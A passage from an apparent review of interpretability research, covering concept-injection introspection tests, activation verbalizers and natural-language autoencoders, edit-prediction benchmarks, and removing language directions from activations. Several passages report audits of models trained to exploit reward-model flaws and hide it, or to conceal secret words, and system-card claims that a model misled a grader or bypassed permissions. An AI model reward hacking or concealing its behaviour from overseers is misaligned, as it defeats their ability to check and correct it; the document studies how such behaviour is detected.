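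They used logits to estimate how far these larger models leaned toward "yes" or "no" at each intermediate layer. On the question about thoughts, steering raised the ratio of "yes" to "no" at least tenfold in many cases, even in trials where the model went on to answer "no". On the unrelated questions, steering left the ratio at or below its normal level in most layers. This is close to the comparison Godet had asked for.

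In another control, Lederman and Mahowald steered Qwen and showed it a transcript in which a researcher asked a different model about injected thoughts. Qwen had no way to know about the other model, yet at many layers it reported an injection in that model as often as in itself. At some early layers it did so much less often, and in an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own states. But the transcript prompt was also much longer than the prompt about Qwen itself. When they wrote an equally long prompt about Qwen, detection fell just as far, so they withdrew the interpretation.

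The models mostly guessed at the content. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while right ones took up to 43 words on average. When the researchers turned off the steering before the answer began, Qwen detected injections about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less when the injections were in the later layers. This supports Sridharan's account of how models name the concept. It also explains the mismatch test, since a model that notices only that something is unusual would say "yes" whichever concept the question mentioned.

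### Looking inside the model

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how models detect injected thoughts, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. Lindsey was one of their advisers. They found features they call gates, which promote the answer "no" and are most active when nobody has altered the model. Injections activate many features in earlier layers, which suppress the gates. When the researchers restored the gates to their normal level during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

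They also tested whether some concept vectors point toward "yes". If so, subtracting one concept vector from another might trigger detection, but subtracting them in the opposite order should not. Among pairs of easily detected concepts, both orders triggered detection 23% of the time, which is good evidence against a simple bias toward "yes".

Macar's circuit is weaker evidence against a loss of confidence. Many of the gates are active in or just before negative answers to ordinary questions. If injections suppress a general mechanism for saying "no", "no" should become less likely on every question, and the circuit would explain Godet's result rather than refute it. Measuring the same gates while an altered model answers "Is the Earth flat?" would help settle this.

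The comparison with earlier stages of training has the same problem. Before Gemma learned to act as an assistant, it claimed to detect a thought in 42% of trials without an injection and in about as many with one. Macar and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges later, in training on pairs of better and worse answers. But that later training made Gemma confident in answering "no", and the earlier model had hardly any such confidence for an injection to weaken.

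The highest detection rates are harder to explain by a loss of confidence, which could raise detection to 50% at most. Gemma detected the vector for "trees" in 97% of trials. Removing the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests raised its overall detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose only from 0% to 7.3%.

### Changing the prompt instead of the activations

Even if a model detects injections, it may only be detecting that something is odd. In Lindsey's experiment, "my activations have been altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, separated the two claims by adding trials in which the prompt pushed the model toward a concept without any change to its activations. Four open models often reported injections in these trials, even when explicitly told to distinguish injection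 from prompting.

Singh and colleagues argue that introspection requires privileged access, meaning that the report depends on internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input. Injection experiments meet this requirement by design, since the text is the same with and without the vector. Singh and colleagues also require the model to represent its own state as a state. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a model's activations exceed a certain size would detect many injections, but few people would say it was introspecting.

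This is a stricter standard than Lindsey's main results require, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues say they don't claim to meet it. Whether a model meets it mostly affects what we should call the ability. A model that reliably noticed when something was odd would still be useful, but we couldn't tell from its report whether the cause was in its activations or its prompt.

### Letting another model write the sentences

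Without an injection, it is harder to show that a model has privileged access to its own activations. In neurofeedback experiments, people watch a measure of their own brain activity and learn to change it. Earlier researchers tried something similar with language models, showing them sentences with labels computed from the models' own activations. The models learned to predict the labels, but Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the input did at least as well.

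*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, October 2026) includes a control for this. A model wrote a sentence, saw a score computed from its activations on that sentence, and tried to raise or lower the score over 20 turns. The researchers used 42 different scores, most chosen to have no obvious relation to the text. In control sessions, the model saw random numbers instead.

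Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by 24 points on a scale of roughly 100, and Qwen3.5-27B moved its scores by 11. Three other models barely moved theirs.

Then the researchers let each model write sentences for the others, with the score still coming from the model that read them. If access to its own activations helped, a model should do better on itself than an outsider of equal skill would. They estimated what to expect from

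expected effect = average + skill of the writer + responsiveness of the reader

using only pairs of different models. Suppose the average is 5 points, the writer is 8 points better than average, and the reader's scores are 2 points easier to move. The expected effect is 15, and a model with privileged access should move its own scores by more than that.

None of the five did so by a statistically significant amount. Gemma was good at moving everyone's scores, apparently because it learned from the conversation which sentences worked. Without the outside writers, its 24 points would have looked like control over its own activations.

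A model might also change how it processes a sentence, regardless of who wrote it. To test this, Baldelli and colleagues made ten models repeat a fixed sentence, so that only the displayed scores differed. Three models still moved their scores in the right direction. After 30 turns, the gap between trying to raise the score and trying to lower it was 1.8 points in Qwen3.5-27B, 1.1 in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.4 in Gemma-4-31B. In the other seven models, the gap was within 0.2 points of zero.

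These effects are tiny, but word choice can't explain them. They concern a model's control of its activations, not its reports about those activations, so they neither support nor refute Lindsey's result.

### Small open models and large ones

In small open models, a "yes" to Lindsey's question about injected thoughts is not evidence of introspection. The clearest numbers come from Llama 3.1 8B, in *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025). The strongest injection at the first layer shifted the logit difference by 3.19 on the question about thoughts and by 3.22 on factual questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999. Without the factual questions as a control, the same data would have given a detection accuracy of 97%.

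Small models can still use information about the injection. Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one they had altered. It was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, though only when they injected the vector in the first few layers. A general shift toward "yes" can't explain this result, because the model had to pick a sentence. A developer of a similar five-sentence test reported, in a comment on *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs*, that accuracy increases with model size. These tests need an unrelated question too. If the injection also made the model pick the altered sentence when asked "Which sentence mentions a squirrel?", it would just be drawing the model's attention to that sentence.

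The models don't divide neatly by size alone. In a comment on Godet's post, a reader who tested Gemma 2 found that the two curves separated for some concepts, such as "sandwich", and rose together for others, such as "water". Separation was more common in the 27-billion-parameter version than in the 9-billion one. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text. In one of them, injections never changed a correct "no" to "yes" on 100 unrelated questions. That control only counts answers, so it could miss a shift too small to change one.

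The evidence favors the view that the largest open models detect some injected thoughts without knowing their content. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B* reports no successes in 400 trials on one of the two models that Lederman and Mahowald tested, but the two results are much closer than they look. According to *LLM introspection research is missing Nisbett and Wilson's …*, the 400-trial experiment used only two concepts and a compressed version of the model. It also injected the concepts at layers 70 to 100, while Lederman and Mahowald got their best results at layer 30. At layer 80, they found that Llama named the right concept only 0.7% of the time, which would give about three successes in 400 trials.

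It is still unclear whether Claude detects injected thoughts. Lindsey's control rules out a large general shift toward "yes", but it could have missed a moderate one. The 20% success rate also depends on Claude naming the concept while the steering is on, and in other models such naming is mostly leakage. The absence of false alarms shows that the injection caused the answers, but it doesn't show that the model recognized the injection. Commenters on the Llama post agreed that the mismatch test on Claude would be decisive and that only Anthropic could run it. That test would show whether Claude knows what the injected thought is about. To show whether Claude detects injections at all, Anthropic would need to publish the logit differences for its unrelated questions, preferably including some that Claude is unsure about.

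## Describing activations in words: giving the describer only the text

Researchers can pass a model's activations to a second language model, called a verbalizer, and have it describe them instead of asking the first model about its own states. Because the description is ordinary text, a verbalizer is much easier to use than a probe or an SAE.

The mechanistic claim is that this text reveals what the first model, the target, is computing or what information it contains. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a public announcement of one such tool, is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text".

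But activations also hold much of the text the target has just processed. Suppose a verbalizer receives the activations from "the soup was cold" and describes an unhappy customer. It may have decoded the target's assessment of the review, or it may have recovered the words "soup" and "cold" and inferred the rest itself, as any language model could. Researchers call the second case text inversion. The obvious control is to give a language model the text without the activations.

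### How verbalizers work

Patchscopes, a method from 2024, needs no training. The researcher records the target's activation for one token and pastes it into a verbalizer that is processing a prompt such as "The name of the city is". The verbalizer then continues the sentence. It is usually a copy of the target, so it can already partly decode the activation.

Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) finetunes the verbalizer on activations paired with questions and answers about them. The verbalizer receives one layer's activations for every token in the text.

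Activation oracles extend this training to more kinds of tasks. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used about a million examples. Some were questions about a system prompt, some were yes/no questions about a text, and some asked the oracle to predict the words just before or after the recorded activations. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens. At each one, the researchers add an activation from the target, v, to the oracle's own activation, h:

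h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

This rescales v to the length of h, so only v's direction matters. The operation is the same as steering, but the goal is for the oracle to describe the vector.

Natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) work without questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together. A verbalizer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and a reconstructor has to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

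FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here ĥ is the rebuilt activation and h̄ is the average of all activations. Guessing h̄ every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This training rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true. Before it began, the researchers trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary texts. The verbalizer therefore started out summarizing the input, which makes text inversion a natural worry.

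### What the text alone can do

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) tested Patchscopes and LIT on questions used in earlier work on both methods. For example, the target model processes a text about the United States, and the verbalizer must name the country's currency. In the control, an ordinary copy of the same model received the text and the question.

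They also tested whether the activations contain enough of the text to explain the verbalizers' scores. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to rebuild a text from its activations, then gave the rebuilt text, with any errors, to a language model that had no access to the activations.

The table shows the share of right answers for Llama 3.1 8B. The rebuilt text in the last column comes from the activations of all tokens at layer 15.

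| Question | LIT | Patchscopes | Original text only | Rebuilt text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| A food's country | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| An athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| A product's company | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| A star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
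| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On average, the model with only the text did as well as LIT and much better than Patchscopes. With another model, Ministral 8B, the text-only approach averaged 0.68, compared with 0.61 for LIT and 0.27 for Patchscopes.

Patchscopes did this badly even though Li and colleagues scored it generously. They pasted the activation into each layer of the verbalizer in turn and counted Patchscopes as correct if any of the outputs contained the right answer. When they pasted a layer-15 activation into only the first layer, the average score was below 0.10.

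LIT did significantly better than the text-only model on both questions about athletes. This may be because LIT had learned to answer briefly, while the text-only model sometimes reached the 20-token limit before giving its answer.

LIT was not given the text, so whatever it used must have come from the activations. The baseline shows that we can't identify what that was from these questions. It could be the target's knowledge that Americans pay in dollars, or just the words "United States", with the verbalizer supplying the rest. The rebuilt text shows that the words would have been enough to reach LIT's average score, but it doesn't show that LIT works this way.

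### When the two models know different facts

If the target and the verbalizer store the same facts, a right answer could come from either. Li and colleagues therefore finetuned the target, but not the verbalizer, on biographies of invented people, each with a country, a favorite food and four other attributes. The target then processed a text containing a person's name, and the verbalizer had to state that person's attributes.

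In one version, the attributes fit the names, so a name alone hinted at the country. LIT got 72% of the countries right in this version, and 3% after the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. When the verbalizer was given activations from the target that had learned the shuffled facts, it was better at naming the original, stereotyped attributes than the ones the target had learned. In a third version, with invented foods and countries, both methods scored 0% in every category.

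Li and colleagues then reversed the arrangement by training the verbalizer, not the target, on the invented facts. A faithful verbalizer should have been unable to recover those facts from the target's activations. But LIT's answers matched them 12 to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes' answers matched 24 to 50% of the time. Some of these answers were probably correct by chance, since there were few possible answers. But the target had not been trained on the invented foods and countries, so the answers must have come from the verbalizer.

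This shows that a correct description doesn't have to come from the target's knowledge. The 0% scores are weaker evidence that verbalizers can't convey such knowledge, because the activations may barely have contained the facts. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues finetuned models on their own version of the shuffled biographies. The models answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but did little better than chance on yes/no questions about the same facts.

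Broader training also helped. On the shuffled facts, their activation oracles for open models answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained verbalizers. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered correctly 35% of the time.

### Secret words

A cleaner way to rule out text inversion is to ask about something that isn't in the text. In the secret-word test, researchers finetune a model to give hints about a word such as "moon" without ever writing it. They record the model's activations while it processes a request for a hint, then ask the oracle for the word.

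The oracle was trained only on the original model, so its weights contain no information about the finetuned copy's hidden word. This rules out both problems that Li and colleagues found.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues' oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that examined a model's internals. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested four oracles with 20 possible words and found them right on 17 to 65% of samples. Random guessing would be right on 5%.

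*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) controls for the text by running three copies of a model, each hiding a different word, on exactly the same text. The verbalizer gave a different answer for each copy, which it could not have done by only recovering the text.

These results refute the claim that verbalizers can convey only the input. But an auditor who wants the secret may not need a verbalizer. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues tested three kinds of secret, and a prompt-only method beat their oracle on one. The best prompting method had the model complete a user's message that began with words like "The secret is".

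In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) looked for questions about ordinary reasoning that would also resist text inversion. They had a language model split a piece of step-by-step reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first. The oracle then had to answer it from the first part's activations.

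They trained their oracle on these questions. In a separate test, they asked why a model was about to backtrack. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50, which was better than the same model did when given the full text. This is one of the few cases where activations have helped with a natural behavior, though the score is low and a language model graded the answers.

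A larger audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is harder to interpret. They studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit supposed flaws in its reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. Claude had read about the flaws in fabricated documents, and further training had taught it to hide what it was doing. AI agents with an NLA could find the cause of this behavior even without access to the training data, while an SAE didn't reliably help.

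However, the researchers had made this NLA from a copy of the altered model, and they acknowledge that the NLA's weights already contained some knowledge of the fabricated documents. The NLA may have drawn on that knowledge instead of the activations, as in Li's reversed test. An auditor might not care, since the copy learned the secret from the same documents. But researchers could check by feeding activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 to the same NLA. If it mentioned the flaws just as often, the activations would not be the source.

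### Invented details

Verbalizers also produce unsupported claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) split the output of four NLAs released by Anthropic into separate claims and had a language model check each against the source text. The text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93% of the claims.

In an example from an NLA they trained themselves, the source text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description was right that the text was about a real name, but gave the name as "Kristopher Ellis" and then "Tracy Ellzell".

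Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also found many false details, and reported that the rate of these errors stayed about the same during training. They advise reading NLA output for its themes and trusting a detail more if it appears at several tokens. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, the error rate rose as reconstruction improved. They reduced the increase by training the reconstructor on the range of activations that fit a description, instead of a single best guess.

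The descriptions can be useful despite the figure of 76 to 93%. From a description alone, another model could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. The check also counts anything missing from the text as unsupported, so it would count a correctly identified secret word that way. It measures how far the descriptions depart from the input, so we can't use it to work out how many claims about the target's own processing are true.

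*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) found a similar mix of useful themes and unreliable details in one released NLA. It used the NLA's own reconstructor to select which of two descriptions better matched an activation. The reconstructor selected the real description over one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it selected the original only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points), compared with 50% by chance.

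Denamganaï treated the original descriptions as true. If most of their details were already wrong, adding one more error might make little difference. The 60.2% may therefore partly reflect the same problem Lek and colleagues measured.

The oracles' stated confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. When Torrielli and colleagues asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100, one oracle gave 100 both when it had the secret word right and when it had it wrong. Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the answers agreed worked much better, with 75% agreement for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

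Bauer and colleagues tried a similar filter on the secret-word test. Keeping only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases met that threshold.

The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) removes this influence by turning an activation into text before any question is asked. The method is explicitly text inversion, and it doesn't show that the recovered text contains anything beyond the input.

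### Predicting what an edit will do

A verbalizer that can find a secret word might not help explain ordinary behavior. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?* with a system called CHIVE. The team, from Anthropic and its fellows program, included developers of both activation oracles and NLAs. They reasoned that a good explanation of a behavior should help predict what would change it.

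The procedure has five steps:

1. Give the target thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Have Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and pick out unexpected behavior.
3. Have an AI agent edit the prompt, collect 30 new responses, and measure how much the rate of the behavior changed. It runs about 10 to 15 of these experiments for each behavior.
4. Have a judge check how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.
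5. Show another model, the predictor, the original transcript and one of the edits, and ask how likely the edit is to change the behavior.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a program that contained the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused the error.

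These measured rates, not anyone's explanation, determine the right answers for the predictor. An edit counts as changing the behavior if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moved the rate by at most 15. The researchers left out edits that fell in between. A full investigation cost about $2.

Some predictors had only the transcript. Others could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times for each edit. The table shows the AUROC of three predictors on 1,294 edits to Gemma's prompts.

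| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The result was the same for a second target, Qwen3-8B. Changing the number of tool calls, or the number of tokens the NLA and SAE covered, never moved Opus's score more than 0.012 from the transcript-only score. Having another Claude model spend a night improving each tool's prompts and settings didn't help either.

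The predictors did use the tools, which sometimes helped. In one case, Gemma had described a piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimization, but the code was a by-product of a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code. The NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned optimization but never decompilers. The predictor correctly concluded that Gemma would describe the code the same way without the surrounding decompiler output.

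In another case, a user asked about the goals that people set on the streaming site Twitch. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference, but the change eliminated the behavior. With only the transcript, the predictor had leaned slightly toward the right answer.

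The predictors needed a link between a cause and a behavior, which the tools almost never provided. The NLA's output explicitly identified the edited part of the prompt as the cause of the behavior for only 3 of the 479 edits that had an effect (0.6%). Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of these edits, but also for 30% of edits with no effect. Adding the clues to the transcript-only prediction improved its AUROC by just 0.001.

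This greatly weakens the claim that these tools explain why a model did something, at least when the cause is in the prompt. The transcript-only score of about 0.81 left room for improvement, but nobody knows how much of the remaining gap could be predicted without running the experiment.

The researchers tested only behaviors that an edit to the prompt could change. This favors the transcript, because the predictor could always see some of the cause. Denamganaï argues that a monitor reading activations can beat one reading the transcript only on questions that the transcript doesn't settle.

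The predictors also weren't allowed to steer the model or replace its activations, because that would come close to running the experiment. The result therefore applies only to tools that read activations.

### Audits and system cards

The same kinds of tools had clearly helped in earlier audits of models trained to hide something. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues argue that they helped there because a secret trained into a model shows up as something out of place, such as "moon" in a conversation that never mentions it, while the cause of an ordinary mistake is already in the conversation and so doesn't stand out.

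Another defense is that verbalizers are for suggesting explanations, which researchers then test by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw that NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This led them to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language.

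Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested this defense on four behaviors from the NLA paper. They gave two older Claude models a description of each behavior and asked for five possible causes. For each behavior, the cause the NLA had pointed to was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. This suggests that the NLA was not essential, but the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers and may have made those answers easier to guess.

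The most important use of NLAs is in system cards, the documents developers publish about testing a new model. Anthropic has used NLAs to support statements that a model privately suspected it was being tested or knew that it was misleading a grader, and nobody can check these statements directly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked indirectly whether NLAs detect evaluation awareness. On 10 of 16 evaluations, NLA descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected a test in more than 5% of transcripts. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a suspicion. The rate was 4% in a sample of ordinary coding sessions. More realistic prompts lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

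In both comparisons, the text differs along with anything the model might believe, as it does in the studies of evaluation-awareness probes. So a model that read only the transcripts might also flag the tests more often than the coding sessions.

The researchers also steered Opus 4.6 toward or away from evaluation awareness, and the NLA's descriptions changed accordingly. This is a useful positive control, but the researchers added the signal themselves, so it doesn't show that the signal is there without steering.

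In a summary on Anthropic's alignment blog, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues say their result neither validates nor invalidates using these tools in system cards, and they think the tools can still be valuable. The behaviors in system cards are more sophisticated than most of the ones they tested, so the model may represent them more clearly. A statement about what a model believed also differs from a prediction about an edit.

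But they point out that such statements often imply a causal claim. For example, a system card's report that a model saw bypassing its permissions as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it seen this as illegitimate. They conclude that causal claims based on these tools "should only be treated as suggestive evidence" until the tools do better on tests like theirs.

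They also note that most case studies in system cards don't include a comparison with someone who has read only the transcript, so readers can't tell how much of a finding came from the activations. They recommend that future investigations separate what the transcript already shows from what only the tool revealed.

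## Removing language from activations: changing the language of the prompt

Language models usually do worse on math problems in Swahili or Telugu than in English. One possible reason is that a model has a single reasoning process for all languages, and information about the current language interferes with it. In *When Less Language is More*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this by suppressing language information in the middle layers of ten open models. Average accuracy rose in all ten, and they concluded that reasoning and language are separable inside the models.

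This mechanistic claim rests on an edit to the activations, which is stronger evidence than a probe because it changes what the model does. But accuracy may have risen for other reasons, such as the model switching from Swahili to English in its answers.

### How the edit works

Zhao and colleagues estimated the language directions separately at each layer:

1. Run 7,500 math problems, machine-translated into ten languages, through the model and record the activation at the last token of each prompt.
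2. Average the activations for each language. The content of individual problems mostly cancels out.
3. Separate what the averages share from how they differ, and keep the few directions that account for most of the differences.

These directions span the language subspace. If they are the columns of a matrix U, at right angles to each other and of length 1, the edit is

h′ = h − λUUᵀh

Here UUᵀh is the part of the activation h that lies in the language subspace, and λ is the fraction of that part to remove. Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the only language direction is (1, 0). With λ = 1 the result is (0, 4), and with λ = 0.3 it is (2.1, 4). A negative λ strengthens the language part, so λ = −0.3 gives (3.9, 4).

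The researchers used values from 0 to 0.4 in the middle layers and from −0.4 to 0 in the higher ones. The edit therefore weakened language information where they thought the reasoning happened, then strengthened it near the output to keep the answer in the right language.

The main math test was MGSM, which has 250 grade-school problems in each of eleven languages. Average accuracy rose by 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Fidelity, the share of responses in the language of the question, rose or barely changed. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 69.82% to 70.76%, or 26 more correct answers out of 2,750, although it fell by 3.2 points in Bengali. Fidelity in that model rose from 79.75% to 84.44%.

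A better argument for the claim is that the effect depended on the strength of the edit. Removing more of the language part raised accuracy further, and adding to it lowered accuracy. However, Zhao and colleagues found that stronger removal made models answer in English more often, which they described as a trade-off.

### Changing the examples instead of the activations

*Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar et al., 2026) tested whether changing the prompt could produce the same gain. A normal prompt for a Swahili problem contained eight worked examples, the problem, and a cue for the answer, all in Swahili. The prompt-language switch replaced the examples and the cue with English or Chinese versions but left the problem in Swahili and the activations unedited.

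The table gives changes in percentage points. The figures for the edit are those that Zhao's team published.

| Model | Edit: accuracy | Edit: fidelity | English switch: accuracy | English switch: fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.94 | +4.69 | +1.78 | −64.71 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode | +1.27 | +0.03 | +1.87 | −80.44 |
| R1-Distill-7B | +2.40 | +1.20 | +1.07 | −22.49 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | +1.52 | +0.08 | +6.53 | −76.76 |

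Switching the prompt to English raised accuracy in every model, usually by more than the activation edit had. But three of the four models then answered mostly in the wrong language, and the fourth, R1-Distill-7B, did so nearly a quarter of the time. Switching to Chinese had less consistent effects. It raised accuracy by 3.42 points in Qwen2.5-7B and cut fidelity by 95.45 points, but it slightly lowered accuracy in GLM-Z1 and in Qwen3's thinking mode.

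The switch results are averages over nine languages, excluding English and Chinese, while the published results for the edit are averages over all eleven. This difference hardly matters for Qwen2.5-7B, where the edit's gain on the same nine languages is 0.93 points. Differences in prompts, answer lengths and scoring matter more, so the table can't show which method is better.

### Counting only answers in the right language

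Punglia and colleagues also ran their own edits on Qwen2.5-7B, in 37 versions that varied the choice of directions, their number, and the way of removing them. They judged the edits by joint accuracy, which counts a response only if the answer is correct and in the language of the problem:

joint accuracy = (1/N) Σ [answer correct] × [language correct]

Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. *Learn Globally, Speak Locally* (2025) had already used this measure to show that accuracy can be misleading. After finetuning on English reasoning, a Qwen model answered in the right language only 31.0% of the time, and its joint accuracy on MGSM fell from 58.1% to 21.9%.

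| Edit to Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy | Fidelity | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Ten directions, reduced strength | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| One direction | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The second row is the edit with the highest accuracy. With this edit, 11.9% of responses were correct but in the wrong language (accuracy minus joint accuracy), compared with 0.2% without an edit. These responses account for the whole apparent gain.

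The edit may not have helped the model reason in English. Punglia and colleagues cut off responses in these runs at 512 tokens, and without an edit, 78.8% of Telugu responses and 36.8% of Bengali ones reached that limit. Models usually need more tokens to write Telugu than English, so switching to English could raise accuracy just by letting more responses finish within the limit.

The edit in the last row removed a single direction and raised joint accuracy by 1.60 points. Only three of the 37 edits raised joint accuracy. The researchers chose the best one on the same problems they used to report its score, so they say the result needs confirmation on new problems.

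### Language remains readable

Besides changing the model's answers, removing language should make the language harder to read from the activations. Punglia and colleagues tested this by training probes to identify which of the eleven languages a problem was in, then removing ten language directions completely (λ = 1).

In three of the four models, the accuracy of a probe trained before the removal fell from 100% to between 24 and 36% afterwards. But a new probe trained on the edited activations was at least 99.7% accurate in every setting. The old probe's failure therefore didn't show that most of the language information was gone. The edit had removed the information that the old probe used, and other directions still identified the language.

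The original edit was even less likely to remove the information, because its λ never exceeded 0.4. If λ is 0.3, the language part keeps 70% of its size, and a new probe can compensate by giving it more weight.

The ten directions also captured only part of the difference in activations between two translations of the same problem. In the middle layers, where they did worst, they accounted for 24 to 45% of it. Directions chosen without language labels, because activations varied most along them, did slightly better in two of the four models.

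These results refute the idea that the subspace contains all of a model's language information, but they don't rule out a benefit from reducing part of that information. Punglia and colleagues also note that the model may not use the information the new probes detected.

### What the switch leaves unexplained

The prompt switch reproduces the gain in accuracy, but not with the little or no loss of fidelity that Zhao and colleagues reported. Punglia and colleagues say that the losses in their own experiments are not a reason to reinterpret the published gains.

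One reason for the difference may be tuning. Punglia and colleagues used fixed edits for all languages. The code that Zhao's team released chooses strengths separately for each language by maximizing

2 × (gain in accuracy) + (gain in fidelity)

This favors edits that keep the right language. It could also pick up lucky results if the team tuned the strengths on the test problems, and luck could account for much of a gain of 26 answers. Punglia's team could not tell whether this version of the code had produced the published numbers.

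Baseline language fidelity also differed between the studies. Before the edit, Qwen2.5-7B answered in the right language 79.75% of the time in the original study and 99.82% in the new one, so its fidelity could hardly have risen in the new study. Qwen3-8B had little fidelity to lose in the original study, where it answered in the right language only about 27% of the time both before and after the edit.

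Zhao's published averages don't show how often the same response was both correct and in the right language. For Qwen2.5-7B, this joint accuracy could have been anywhere from 49.6% to 69.8% before the edit and from 55.2% to 70.8% after it. Publishing joint accuracy for the original responses would settle whether the edit helped.

Switching to English can't explain all of the original gains, since accuracy also rose on English problems, from 79.2% to 84.8% in a distilled Llama model. The interference account doesn't explain this gain very well either, because Zhao and colleagues found that the edit barely changed English activations.

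The switch and the edit might work the same way. English examples could move the activations for a Swahili problem toward those for English, which is roughly what the edit was meant to do. Researchers could check by measuring how much the switch changes the activations within the language subspace. The control removes most of the support that higher accuracy alone gave the interference claim, but it doesn't refute it.

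### Asking for the right language

English examples can help a model but also make it answer in English. Punglia and colleagues kept the English examples and cue in GLM-Z1's prompt and added one sentence asking it to answer in the original language. Accuracy was higher than with the normal prompt (74.62% compared with 70.76%), and so was language fidelity (97.02% compared with 94.53%).

A second run, with a different random seed, was less favorable:

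| Prompt for GLM-Z1 | Joint accuracy, first run | Joint accuracy, second run |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the original language | 70.44% | 73.78% |
| English examples and cue | 14.71% | 15.47% |
| The same, with a request for the original language | 72.49% | 72.04% |

The request clearly repairs the damage done by the switch, but it is uncertain whether the result is better than that of a normal prompt. With Chinese examples, the request raised joint accuracy only to about 58 to 60%.

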